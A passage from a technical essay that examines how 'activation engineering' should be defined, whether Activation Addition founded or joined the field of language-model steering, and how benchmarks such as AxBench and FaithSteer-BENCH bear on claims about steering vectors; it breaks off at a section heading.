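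The argument works well for the word "adaptation". Somebody who wants a chatbot to stop giving medical advice should compare all the available methods, whether they change weights or activations. But the definition also covers rewording the prompt, so it describes a much larger family than activation engineering. The paper treats steering as a separate member of that family that works "without parameter updates". It therefore supports a common name for all these methods, but "activation engineering" would be a strange choice because the family includes prompting.

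The mechanism does matter for some purposes. The paper recommends changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and permanent, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context.

### What a change at run time offers

Other methods share each of the three practical advantages that could justify a separate name for steering: the user can switch it off, vary it between requests, and combine several vectors.

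The same paper rates LoRA, adapters and soft prompts as fully reversible, like steering, and only full fine-tuning and training from human feedback as irreversible. Even those can be undone if the developer has kept the original weights and loads them again. At two bytes per number, storing the weights of a model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes, while a steering vector with 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes.

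Steering has a clearer advantage when requests need different changes. A server often runs several users' requests through the same weights at once. The server can add a vector to one user's activations and not to another's, or start adding it in the middle of an answer. Storing the vector in the weights gives every user the same change from the first token to the last. An adapter kept separate from the weights can also vary by user, but it requires two extra matrix multiplications wherever it is applied, while a steering vector requires only an addition.

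*From Weights to Activations* rates steering as mixed for combining several changes, and rates adapters, soft prompts and LoRA as good, although its main text also says that combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains difficult. The paper describes these ratings, which summarise other people's findings, as indicative. Steering vectors can interfere with each other when their directions overlap. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for positive sentiment and (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for politeness. Adding the politeness vector also raises sentiment by 0.6, and adjusting the strength of that vector alone cannot prevent this side effect.

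Changing the model at run time has a drawback too. *From Weights to Activations* warns that it complicates attribution and accountability. An auditor who compares a company's weights with the published ones will find a stored bias, but not a vector that the company adds only while the model is answering.

### Where the weights end

The separate adapter is the hardest case for the broad definition. While LoRA's correction stays apart from the original matrix, the software computes

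$$Wh + BAh,$$

which looks like adding the vector BAh to the activation Wh. The next part of the model then receives something other than what W produced, so this passes the earlier test for direct manipulation. Once the engineer merges the correction into a single matrix W + BA, it fails the test, although the outputs stay the same. One could exclude everything that an engineer could merge into the weights, but that would also exclude Inference-Time Intervention and any other constant vector added at every position.

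It makes more sense to let the definition depend on how somebody makes the change. An adapter counts as part of the model if the developer trains and distributes it as weights, as is usual with LoRA. This is a convention, and a software library could reasonably treat an unmerged adapter as an intervention on activations, but most cases are clear.

| | Found by training | Model's own weights change | Activations altered in use |
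|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | no | no | yes |
| ReFT | yes | no | yes |
| Difference of means saved as a bias | no | yes | no |
| LoRRA, merged | yes | yes | no |
| Representation tuning | yes | yes | no |
| Self-distillation: the teacher | no | no | yes |
| Self-distillation: the student | yes | yes | no |
| Joint training of weights and interventions | yes | yes | yes |

The last row, Adila and colleagues' combined method, is the only one where the answers in the last two columns agree. A definition that requires a frozen model would exclude the whole method, even though it includes an intervention that alters activations in every forward pass. A definition that requires only an inference-time change to activations would include that intervention and classify the accompanying weight update as fine-tuning. The abstract's wording therefore handles this case better than the related-work section's.

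## Did Activation Addition found the field or join it?

Activation Addition might have been the first paper to introduce any of four things: the name "activation engineering", the class of methods it refers to, the operation of adding a vector to a language model's activations, and a way to compute that vector without optimisation. These are independent, so people who agree on all the dates can still disagree about whether the paper founded a field.

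The best case that Activation Addition (ActAdd) founded the field starts with how scattered the earlier work was. By early 2023, researchers had used classifiers to change a language model's activations, searched for vectors that make a model write a given sentence, and edited facts by changing the activation of a name. These papers mostly dealt with different problems and had no common name until Turner's team gave them one and put them in one table. The team also removed a practical obstacle, since earlier methods needed some form of training and theirs needed two short prompts. Panickssery and colleagues then built Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) as an extension of ActAdd. Besides, a founder doesn't have to be the first to do everything in a field. Newton and Leibniz get the credit for calculus, though people calculated areas and tangents long before them.

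The best argument that Activation Addition (ActAdd) joined an existing field is that its central operation had already been published, as the ActAdd team acknowledged. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues added what they called "steering vectors" to the activations of a frozen language model. ActAdd found such vectors in a new way, but so did CAA, mean-centring and many later methods, and nobody says that each of them founded a field.

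### Smile vectors

The arithmetic is older than its use in language models. In 2016, Larsen and colleagues and, separately, White worked with networks that compress a photograph of a face into a latent vector z and then draw the face again from z. They averaged z over faces with some attribute, such as a smile, and subtracted the average over faces without it. Adding the result to the latent vector of a new face,

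$$z' = z + \alpha(\mu_{\text{smile}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}),$$

made the network draw that face smiling. The networks themselves needed training, of course, but the smile vector needed only averages and a subtraction.

Adding White's smile vector also made faces look more feminine, because the women in the photographs smiled more often than the men. White had to balance the data to correct this. The letters "A" and "B" in CAA's data need balancing for the same reason.

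Radford and colleagues did similar arithmetic on the input vectors of an image-generating network. They found the results unstable with one example per concept, but stable when they averaged three. That makes ActAdd's successes with a single pair of prompts more surprising.

Whether smile vectors count as activation engineering depends on what the broad definition covers. Turner and colleagues refer to "model outputs" in that definition and don't restrict it to language models. In the networks of Larsen and White, the second half receives a different z from the one the first half produced, which counts as direct manipulation. In Radford's network, z is the input, so changing it is more like changing a soft prompt. The narrow definition excludes all three because it requires a language model.

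### The Plug-and-Play Language Model

Dathathri and colleagues published the Plug-and-Play Language Model in 2020. It steers GPT-2 at each new token using a separate "attribute model", which estimates how well a text fits a topic or sentiment. The attribute model can be a small classifier or just a list of words.

1. GPT-2 reads the text so far. For every token, its attention modules compute two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions read. Call the whole collection H.
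2. The attribute model estimates log p(a | H), the log-probability that the text has the attribute a.
3. A backward pass through the network gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to H would raise that estimate fastest.
4. The software moves H a short way in that direction and repeats the calculation, usually three to ten times.
5. GPT-2 computes the next-token probabilities from the altered H, and the decoding rule picks a token.

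Each step updates the total change ΔH by

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}, \qquad g = \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H),$$

where α is the step size and γ controls how far the software normalises the gradient. A further term keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the unsteered model, since otherwise the text deteriorates.

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) changes GPT-2's keys and values and leaves its weights fixed. Keys and values are activations, because the model computes them at one layer and one position, so PPLM meets the broad definition. Turner and colleagues also cite it for their narrow definition. But the change it makes, ΔH, depends on the text, so PPLM isn't additive steering with a constant vector. It is also slower than ActAdd. With three steps per token, PPLM needs 120 backward passes to write a 40-token continuation,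 and ActAdd needs none.

### Latent steering vectors

Subramani and colleagues wanted to know whether a frozen language model could produce any given sentence if somebody added the right vector to its activations. They used a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. For a sentence with tokens x₁, …, x_T, they searched by gradient descent for

$$z_x = \arg\max_z \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, z),$$

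where z is a vector that the software adds inside the model. At the middle layers, 768 numbers were enough to make the model reproduce a sentence almost word for word. The outputs scored above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference.

Taken alone, this is closer to storing a sentence than to steering, because the vector produces one sentence and every new sentence requires a new search. ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector, by contrast, is meant to shift whatever text the user supplies.

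But Subramani and colleagues also used their vectors to change the sentiment of reviews. They averaged the vectors of positive sentences, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of the sentence they wanted to rewrite. The activations then become

$$h' = h + z_x + \lambda(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The last term is one average vector minus another, and it is the same for every sentence. It has the form of the difference-of-means vectors that became common after 2023. The remaining difference is that each averaged vector came from its own search, while ActAdd and its successors subtract activations that the model computes anyway.

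Subramani and colleagues' method is the most important precursor for the case that Activation Addition did not found the field. It meets both definitions, even if the narrow one requires a constant vector. Subramani and colleagues also contrasted it with trainable decoding, prompt design and fine-tuning, so they already saw it as a separate approach to controlling a model. Turner and colleagues credit them with the term "steering vector" in the abstract of the October 2024 paper.

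### Editing what a model takes to be true

In April 2023, a month before the ActAdd post, Hernandez and colleagues described REMEDI, a method that changes what a model takes to be true of something named in its prompt. Suppose somebody wants the model to continue a text as if the Louvre were in Rome. The software records an activation h_attr from a text that states the new attribute, passes it through a trained map, and adds the result to the activation h at the word "Louvre":

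$$h' = h + W h_{\text{attr}} + b.$$

REMEDI uses gradient descent to learn the matrix W and the vector b from many examples. Each new edit then needs only a forward pass and a matrix multiplication. The table in the October 2024 paper lists this work under "per-query gradient-based search", which fits Subramani's method but not REMEDI, because REMEDI trains W and b once and reuses them.

The formula shows how close the two methods are. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and let b be −h⁻, where h⁻ comes from a negative contrast prompt. The edit is then

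$$h' = h + (h_{\text{attr}} - h^-),$$

which is ActAdd at a single position with a coefficient of 1. ActAdd therefore amounts to leaving out the training of the map, and its results show that this often works for topics and moods. They say less about facts. The "Eiffel Tower is in Rome" vector worked in GPT-2-XL but failed in Llama-1-13B, and Turner's team did not compare it with REMEDI.

REMEDI meets the broad definition and the narrow one. The added vector depends on the attribute but not on the activation that it changes.

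### The maze network

The most direct precursor is the team's own. In March 2023, they published the experiments with the mouse in the maze. The cheese vector is v = a_c − a_0, the network's activations with cheese minus those without, so subtracting it gives

$$a_c - v = a_0.$$

The team computed the vector at the mouse's starting square. Subtracting it there restores the activations for a maze without cheese, so it is unsurprising that the mouse then ignores the cheese. More interestingly, the same vector kept working after the mouse had moved and the activations had changed. By the end of the month, the team had also made a vector that sent the mouse towards the top right corner when they added it.

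The work has all of ActAdd's main features: two inputs that differ in one respect, a subtraction, and no optimisation. The network was not a language model, so the work meets only the broad definition. ActAdd's contribution was to show that the same method works on text.

### Inference-Time Intervention

In June 2023, a few weeks after the ActAdd post, Li and colleagues posted Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method meant to make a model answer more truthfully. Turner and colleagues describe ITI as similar to their own method but developed independently.

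1. Li and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B on questions that invite common misconceptions, each with a true or a false answer attached. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones.
3. They kept the heads whose probes were most accurate, 48 of them in the main setting.
4. For each of these heads, they subtracted the mean output for false answers from the mean output for true ones and scaled the difference to length one. Call this direction θ_j.
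5. While the model wrote an answer, the software shifted the head's output o_j at every new token.

The shift is

$$o'_j = o_j + \alpha\,\sigma_j\,\theta_j,$$

where σ_j is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ_j. Heads whose outputs vary a lot therefore receive a larger push. In the main setting, α was 15, so the intervention moved each output by fifteen standard deviations, which is about as drastic as ActAdd's anger vector. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had received further training to follow instructions, truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

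ITI uses optimisation only to choose the heads, and its vectors are differences of means. The table in the October 2024 paper therefore puts ITI in the same row as ActAdd, "differences between prompt pairs". Turner and colleagues distinguish the two methods by saying that ITI needs dozens of examples (Li and colleagues say a few hundred) and changes all positions, while ActAdd can work with two prompts and changes only some positions.

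| | Date | What it changes | How researchers find the vector | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile vectors | 2016 | latent vector of an image | difference of means | yes, if it covers image models | no |
| Plug-and-Play Language Model | 2020 | keys and values | gradients, anew for each token | yes | yes, unless the vector must be constant |
| Subramani and colleagues | 2022 | activations at a middle layer | gradient descent for each sentence | yes | yes |
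| Cheese vector | March 2023 | activations of a maze network | one subtraction | yes | no |
| REMEDI | April 2023 | activation at a name | trained map | yes | yes |
| ActAdd | May 2023 | residual stream at a few positions | one subtraction | yes | yes |
| ITI | June 2023 | outputs of chosen heads | difference of means, with probes to choose the heads | yes | yes |

### How the credit to earlier work changed

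In the May 2023 post, the team wrote that they were "not the first" to steer a language model by adding vectors to its residual stream, but claimed to be the first to do so without machine optimisation. They called activation engineering "relatively new" and cited two earlier papers that had added vectors to language models, one from 2022 and one from 2023.

The August 2023 and June 2024 versions of the paper go further and describe the approach as "pioneered by" Subramani and Hernandez and their colleagues. A reader of either version would conclude that ActAdd was a new method within an existing approach.

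In October 2024, Turner and colleagues removed the phrase "pioneered by" from the introduction and the related-work section, and changed the abstract to say "we introduce *activation engineering*". They still cite the earlier papers and describe what each one did. But in the introduction they call activation engineering "a new modality", a page before they trace it back to 2020.

These statements can be read as consistent. In the list of contributions, the team "unify past literature on related topics to introduce" activation engineering, which implies that the literature already existed. "Introduce" probably means, then, that they introduced a concept that groups together methods mostly invented by other people. The abstract alone doesn't make this clear, because its next sentence uses "introduce" again for ActAdd, which the team did invent.

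A later version, written for the 2025 ICLR conference, partly corrects this. In its abstract, Turner and colleagues "introduce a form of activation engineering", which implies that there are other forms. But the words that follow still define the whole class rather than one form of it, and the list of contributions keeps the October wording.

The title also changed. An announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, *ActAdd*, gives the paper's earlier subtitle, "Steering Language Models without Optimization", which describes the specific method. The later title, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, names the broader class of methods. The team's claim to novelty is stronger for the method than for the class.

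The team's confidence varied even about how new the recipe was. The announcement calls ActAdd "unusual" in needing neither gradient descent nor training data beyond the contrast pair. A summary on the website of Gavin Leech, a member of the team, calls it "the first? alignment method" of this kind (the question mark is in the original). That claim is also broader than the one in the May 2023 post, because it covers all alignment methods, not only those that add vectors to activations. Prompting a model to behave well needs no gradient descent or training data either, so the broader claim is hard to defend.

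The conference version also withdraws the claim that ActAdd was the state of the art. In new tests with Llama 3 8B, ActAdd lowered the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.127 to 0.101, while the best competitor reached 0.090. On a dataset from the message board /pol/, ActAdd lowered the score from 0.323 to 0.305, while the best competitor reached 0.205. Turner and colleagues explain that stronger methods have appeared since. This can't be the whole explanation, because PREADD was already in the October comparison and now beats ActAdd on both datasets. Poor results wouldn't change whether ActAdd came first, since the first method of a kind is often not the best. But the case for crediting the team with founding a field has to be based on the idea and its influence, not on the benchmark results.

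### The argument under the 2023 post

Readers disputed the novelty of ActAdd as soon as it appeared. One asked for a fuller comparison with task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues had published in December 2022. In task arithmetic, researchers fine-tune a model on some task, subtract the old weights ϑ₀ from the new weights ϑ₁, and add a multiple of the difference to a model's weights:

$$\vartheta' = \vartheta + \lambda(\vartheta_1 - \vartheta_0).$$

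A negative λ makes the model worse at the task, which is useful if the task was writing toxic text. The formula is the same as ActAdd's, but it uses weights instead of activations.

The reader had at first overlooked most of the post's literature review because of its formatting, but the specific complaint was reasonable, since the post discussed task arithmetic only in a footnote. The team added a paragraph describing task arithmetic as a "dual" version of their own method and noting that it requires fine-tuning. Another reader defended ActAdd because running the model forward on a tiny amount of data takes far less compute than fine-tuning. The critic then asked whether ActAdd performs worse, and suggested comparing the two directly. Nobody in the exchange could cite such a comparison.

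Task arithmetic changes weights, so it falls outside both definitions of activation engineering and can't count as the first example of it. But it makes ActAdd look less novel, because by the end of 2022 machine-learning researchers knew that they could change a language model's behaviour by subtracting one set of its weights from another and adding the difference.

A third reader objected more generally that the team had adapted "well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about. Steering methods can learn a direction or average examples, change weights or activations, and work with images or text, and the reader considered all the combinations variations on one idea. In support, the reader remarked that averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent.

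That remark is exactly right in one case. Take a linear probe that estimates the probability of a property as P(h) = 1/(1 + e^{−w·h}), and start training it from w = 0 on one positive activation h⁺ and one negative activation h⁻. Every probability is then ½, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_w\big[\log P(h^+) + \log(1 - P(h^-))\big] = \tfrac12 h^+ - \tfrac12 h^- = \tfrac12\,(h^+ - h^-).$$

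One training step therefore gives a multiple of ActAdd's vector. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, it gives a multiple of the difference of means. So a "computed" vector differs little from a trained probe, and ITI, which uses both, is very close to ActAdd.

The remark applies less well to the earlier language-model methods. Subramani and colleagues sent gradients back through the language model to find a vector that produces a chosen sentence, rather than training a probe on activations. The first step of that search depends on all the layers above the intervention and generally doesn't equal the difference between two recorded activations. Replacing the search with a plain subtraction was a real change in method, and it wasn't obvious beforehand that this would work well enough.

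Others were much more enthusiastic. One called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in AI alignment they had seen, though less than two weeks later they ranked training from human feedback above it. The critics thought such reactions came partly from readers who didn't know the older work. That may be so, but a method can also impress people who know the older work, and readers' praise for a result doesn't show who obtained it first.

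### Testing the four claims

Turner's team coined the name "activation engineering" in May 2023. In March they had called their technique "algebraic value editing", but they dropped that name because it suggested that they were editing a model's values, which they couldn't show. The new name has also been applied to earlier work, including a December 2022 post on extracting causal directions from language models' activations, which is listed under the forum tag *Activation Engineering*.

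Naming a field is weak evidence of having founded it. Zou and colleagues introduced the term "representation engineering" later in 2023 for a largely overlapping field. If naming were enough, two teams would have founded much the same field within a few months of each other.

ActAdd was not the first method in the class. The table in the October 2024 paper lists five methods in its activations column, and three of them are older than ActAdd. The ActAdd team has a better claim to have described the methods as a class. Subramani and colleagues had distinguished their approach from prompting, decoding and fine-tuning, but they wrote about steering vectors. Turner and colleagues' definition also covers changes that add no vector, and they included head ablation, which other researchers had used since at least 2019 for different purposes. This was useful work, though it consisted of a definition,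 a table and a few paragraphs, and offered no theory of why the methods belong together.

Adding a vector to a language model's activations was not new, and the Activation Addition team never claimed it was. Subramani and colleagues did it in 2022 with constant vectors, and Dathathri and colleagues did it in 2020 with changes recomputed for every token.

Their claim to the recipe is much better. In the discussion of the post, critics pointed to task arithmetic, which needs fine-tuning, and to vectors in image models, but nobody named an earlier paper that steered a language model by adding a vector computed without optimisation. One critic expected that someone had already tried modifying activations for controlled text generation, but did not know of a case. Because these readers were fairly hostile, their failure to name an earlier paper is some evidence that there wasn't one, though they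 may have missed it.

Methods close to ActAdd already existed for language models. Since 2020, researchers doing causal mediation analysis had been copying activations from one prompt's run into another's, without optimisation. ActAdd does the same thing when the user's prompt is the negative contrast prompt and the coefficient is 1. ActAdd was new in applying the difference between two prompts' activations, often scaled up several times, to texts unrelated to either prompt.

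Li and colleagues' independent work also limits how much credit the ActAdd recipe deserves. They arrived at differences of activations within weeks of the ActAdd post, which suggests that somebody would soon have found the method anyway. The version most researchers use today is also closer to their method, ITI, because it averages over many examples and adds the result at every position the model writes, neither of which the original ActAdd did. Nguyen and colleagues use the name ActAdd for a difference of dataset means, which resembles ITI's vectors and the smile vectors of 2016 more than Turner's algorithm.

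In its favour, ActAdd had early followers. *Activation Engineering* lists an August 2023 post by Nina Panickssery, published less than three months after the original post, on using activation steering to change a chat model's sycophancy. CAA came out of this line of work. So ActAdd started a research programme, at least among researchers who read that forum. Zou and colleagues started another, and Subramani's work had already introduced the vocabulary that both could use.

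### How much depends on the definition

A stricter definition moves the start of the field to a later date, but it has to be very strict before ActAdd comes first.

| Definition of activation engineering | Earliest of the methods above | ActAdd |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, for any neural network | smile vectors, 2016 | later member |
| Broad, for language models only | Plug-and-Play Language Model, 2020 | later member |
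| Narrow, as Turner's team words it | Plug-and-Play Language Model, 2020 | later member |
| Narrow, with a constant vector | Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | later member |
| Narrow, with a constant vector found without optimisation | ActAdd, 2023 | first member |

Neither the broad nor the narrow definition settles the dispute in ActAdd's favour, because both include the Plug-and-Play Language Model, Subramani's vectors and REMEDI, which all came earlier. Requiring the vector to be constant excludes only the first of these three.

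Only the definition in the last row makes ActAdd the founder, and hardly anyone uses "activation engineering" that way. That definition would exclude vectors trained by gradient descent, such as BiPO's, as well as ReFT and every method that relies on a classifier. ITI would be a borderline case, since it trains probes but doesn't take its vectors from them. The definition would also contradict Turner and colleagues, who cite the Plug-and-Play Language Model in the sentence where they explain what activation engineering involves.

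## Do findings about steering vectors hold for the whole class?

The definition of activation engineering affects how far test results generalise, as well as who gets the credit. Under the broad definition, the claim "activation engineering is unreliable" applies to clamping, rotation and trained interventions as well as added vectors, while under the narrow definition it applies only to adding a constant vector (h + αv). Most evaluations have tested only constant vectors, so their results can support the narrow claim but don't settle the broad one.

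### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can hide inputs on which a steering vector backfires. If steering raises a score by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average gain is 0.5, which looks like a modest success. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore looked at each question separately. They used Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, both chat models, with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as corrigibility. For each question, they measured

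$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ the one that doesn't. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to produce.

On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope. The answer format explained part of the variation. The model was easier to steer towards "B" on one dataset and towards "A" on another, although each letter was the desired answer equally often in the data used to make the vector. Balancing the data keeps the vector from encoding the letter, but the model can still be easier to steer towards one letter than the other.

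Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work well on the changed ones (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but on average vectors were less effective on the changed prompts. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want a steering vector for something the model doesn't already do.

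All these results concern one operation, adding a constant vector at the last token, and one way of finding the vector. But the paper describes steering vectors as "also known as activation engineering". A reader who accepts that synonym will conclude that activation engineering often backfires, although the experiments included no clamping, ablation or rotation.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

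In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looks for the cause in the activations. Braun built CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B on 36 of these behaviours, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 others to test it. Each vector is the average, over its 250 questions, of the difference between the activations for the two answers. When the individual differences pointed in much the same direction as the vector, steering had a larger effect and backfired less often.

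Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when someone averages them, which makes v short. The ratio

$$M = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert} \ge 1$$

measures the cancellation, and it equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable ones. The lengths of the differences varied about as much, relative to their average, for steerable behaviours as for unsteerable ones. The problem therefore seems to be the direction of the vector, which no choice of strength can correct.

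Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers formed separate groups along v. For the less steerable behaviours, the groups overlapped along v. Braun found other directions that separated them completely, but he fitted those directions to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and checked the separation on the same activations. When each activation has so many more numbers than there are activations, some direction will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random.

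Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to make the vectors, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet every version moved the model in the wrong direction on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. He concludes that the difficulty lies mainly in how the model represents the behaviour. He acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. All the test questions also used the same format, which may have favoured some of the vectors.

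Braun expects the result to hold for other methods that add a constant vector, such as BiPO, but calls it "uncertain" whether it holds for more flexible methods that multiply the activation by a matrix.

### From failed vectors to all activation changes

Someone could still argue that since adding a vector is activation engineering, and it backfires on half the questions about some behaviour, activation engineering can't control that behaviour.

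A model with two numbers per activation, (x, y), shows why this doesn't follow. The value of x determines the answer, and y is 1 for the first type of question and −1 for the second. To produce the behaviour, x has to rise by 3 on the first type and fall by 2 on the second. If the types are equally common, the difference of means is (0.5, 0), and the ratio M is 2.5/0.5 = 5.

| Type of question | Change needed | Adding the difference of means | Adding (0.5 + 2.5y, 0) |
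|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (3, 0) |
| y = −1 | (−2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−2, 0) |

No constant vector moves both types in the right direction, so each fails on half the questions. The change in the last column succeeds on all of them and requires only a matrix multiplication and a constant. LoReFT, the trained intervention from the discussion of frozen models, can represent this change with a single direction.

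The example refutes the inference, but it doesn't show that real behaviours have this structure. A flexible method would also have to learn the factor 2.5 from examples, and with little data it might learn the wrong one. Researchers could test this by training LoReFT on the questions that Tan and colleagues used and counting how many move the wrong way. Neither Tan's team nor Braun ran that test.

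### What AxBench compares

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on free text. They tried to make the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 work a given concept, for instance the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts and 144 example texts for each. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

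$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores nothing.

For the methods that add a vector, 14 strengths were tried per concept, and the strength that did best on half of the instructions was then tested on the other half. The scores below are averages over both models and two layers in each.

| Method | What it changes | Score |
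|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, by an amount that depends on them | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, by a constant vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | activations, by a constant vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | activations, by a constant vector | 0.165 |
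| Linear probe | activations, by a constant vector | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | activations, by a constant vector | 0.026 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering through representations is "far behind simple prompting and finetuning baselines". This is true of the constant vectors, but Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, while under the broad definition it is activation engineering. Reclassifying it changes the conclusion, because the best activation method then comes second overall, ahead of both methods that change the weights. In the smaller model, LoReFT does about as well as prompting (0.701 against 0.698 at one layer and 0.722 against 0.731 at the other). In the larger model, prompting scores about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77, so prompting wins under either classification.

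The results are also a reason to be careful with general claims about steering vectors. The last five methods in the table all use the formula h + αv, yet their scores range from 0.026 to 0.543. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to produce it, scores more than twice as high as the difference of means, although both methods add their vector in the same way.

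The dataset may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so the difference of means could include differences in the two models' writing styles. The concept also appears only in the answers, and Ye and colleagues found that vectors from answers alone steered worst.

The low score for sparse autoencoders also depends on the set-up. In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations, whereas Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature, a method Wu and colleagues tested separately. Wu and colleagues also suspected that poor feature labels were partly to blame. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that autoencoder features come close to LoRA's score on AxBench if researchers select and label them with supervision, and calls this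 a partial rebuttal. The result makes the features look much more useful for steering, but using supervision gives up one of their advantages, that researchers can find them without labelled examples.

The results also change if activation engineering includes reading, as it does when people use the term as a synonym for representation engineering. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. Their score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. The difference of means scored 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 for asking a language model. Linear probes scored 0.940, although they were among the worst methods for steering. The conclusion that prompting beats work on representations therefore applies only to control.

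### From a trained method to simple vectors

The opposite mistake is to assume that LoReFT's result holds for steering vectors. LoReFT is activation engineering in the broad sense, and it scored 0.741 on a benchmark where LoRA scored 0.615. A difference of means requires no gradient descent, but it scored 0.239 on the same benchmark, so LoReFT's result is not a reason to replace fine-tuning with it.

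The argument wrongly combines the advantages of two methods. The one with the high score uses gradient descent to make the example answers more likely, while the one that needs little computation only averages and subtracts. No method in the table has both advantages. The phrase "activation engineering" makes this easy to miss because it correctly describes each method.

It is also unclear why LoReFT does so much better. It differs from the difference of means in at least two ways: it is trained on the desired answers, and the change it makes depends on the activation. ReFT-r1 is also trained, but its change doesn't depend on the activation. It scores in between, which suggests that training accounts for part of the gap. But the supervised steering vector is also trained on the desired answers and scores close to zero, so training alone isn't enough. The benchmark compared complete methods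 and wasn't designed to separate the effect of the operation from the effect of the training.

### Do these methods preserve capabilities?

The claim that activation engineering preserves a model's capabilities is based largely on results with constant vectors. Turner and colleagues found almost no change in general knowledge with one vector, and Panickssery and colleagues found small changes with several. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more strictly. They chose one strength per method on separate data and kept it for every later test, as a company would have to after releasing a product. They tested whether the method controls the behaviour, whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether the control still works when the prompt changes.

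The paper's title refers to "inference-time steering", and the paper gives activation scaling and sparse autoencoders as examples. But all four methods it tests add a constant vector at one layer. The vectors come from CAA, two kinds of principal component analysis, and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). The behaviours include refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, again tested with multiple-choice questions.

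When the target was refusal, CAA preserved capabilities well enough to pass on all four models, while ITI failed on all four. The two methods based on principal components also caused larger losses than CAA on the Llama models. So whether steering preserves a model's capabilities may depend on which constant vector is used, even when the formula for adding it is the same.

CAA and ITI both failed the test of control with all four models, although the share of answers that matched the target rose in every case.

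| Refusal | Unsteered | CAA | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

To pass, a method had to reach a high enough level, improve enough on the unsteered model and be stable enough across questions. A method failed if it missed any of these thresholds. A failure is useful to know about when deciding whether to deploy a particular vector, but it is not evidence that the vector has no effect.

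The results on robustness are harder to interpret. The most damaging change to the prompt was to encode it in Base64, a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The average probability of the target answer then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 for both methods, on refusal and on hallucination, in every model. This is roughly what a model would score by guessing between two options. Models of this size may simply be unable to read the encoded questions, in which case no steering method could have done well. The score for robustness doesn't rule this out, because it compares the steered model only with itself:

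$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{probability of the target under stress}}{\text{probability of the target on plain questions}}.$$

The score also favours weak steering. For CAA on refusal, it is 0.51/0.77 ≈ 0.66 in Llama 2 7B, which fails, and 0.48/0.58 ≈ 0.83 in Gemma, which passes. Gemma did no better on the encoded questions, but it passes because steering was weaker on the plain ones. Adding a role to the prompt or rewording its template had milder effects and sometimes strengthened the steering. Ding and colleagues are right that a good result on plain questions doesn't guarantee a good one elsewhere, but the Base64 test is weak evidence that steering vectors are brittle and no evidence about other operations.

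### Damage from strong interventions

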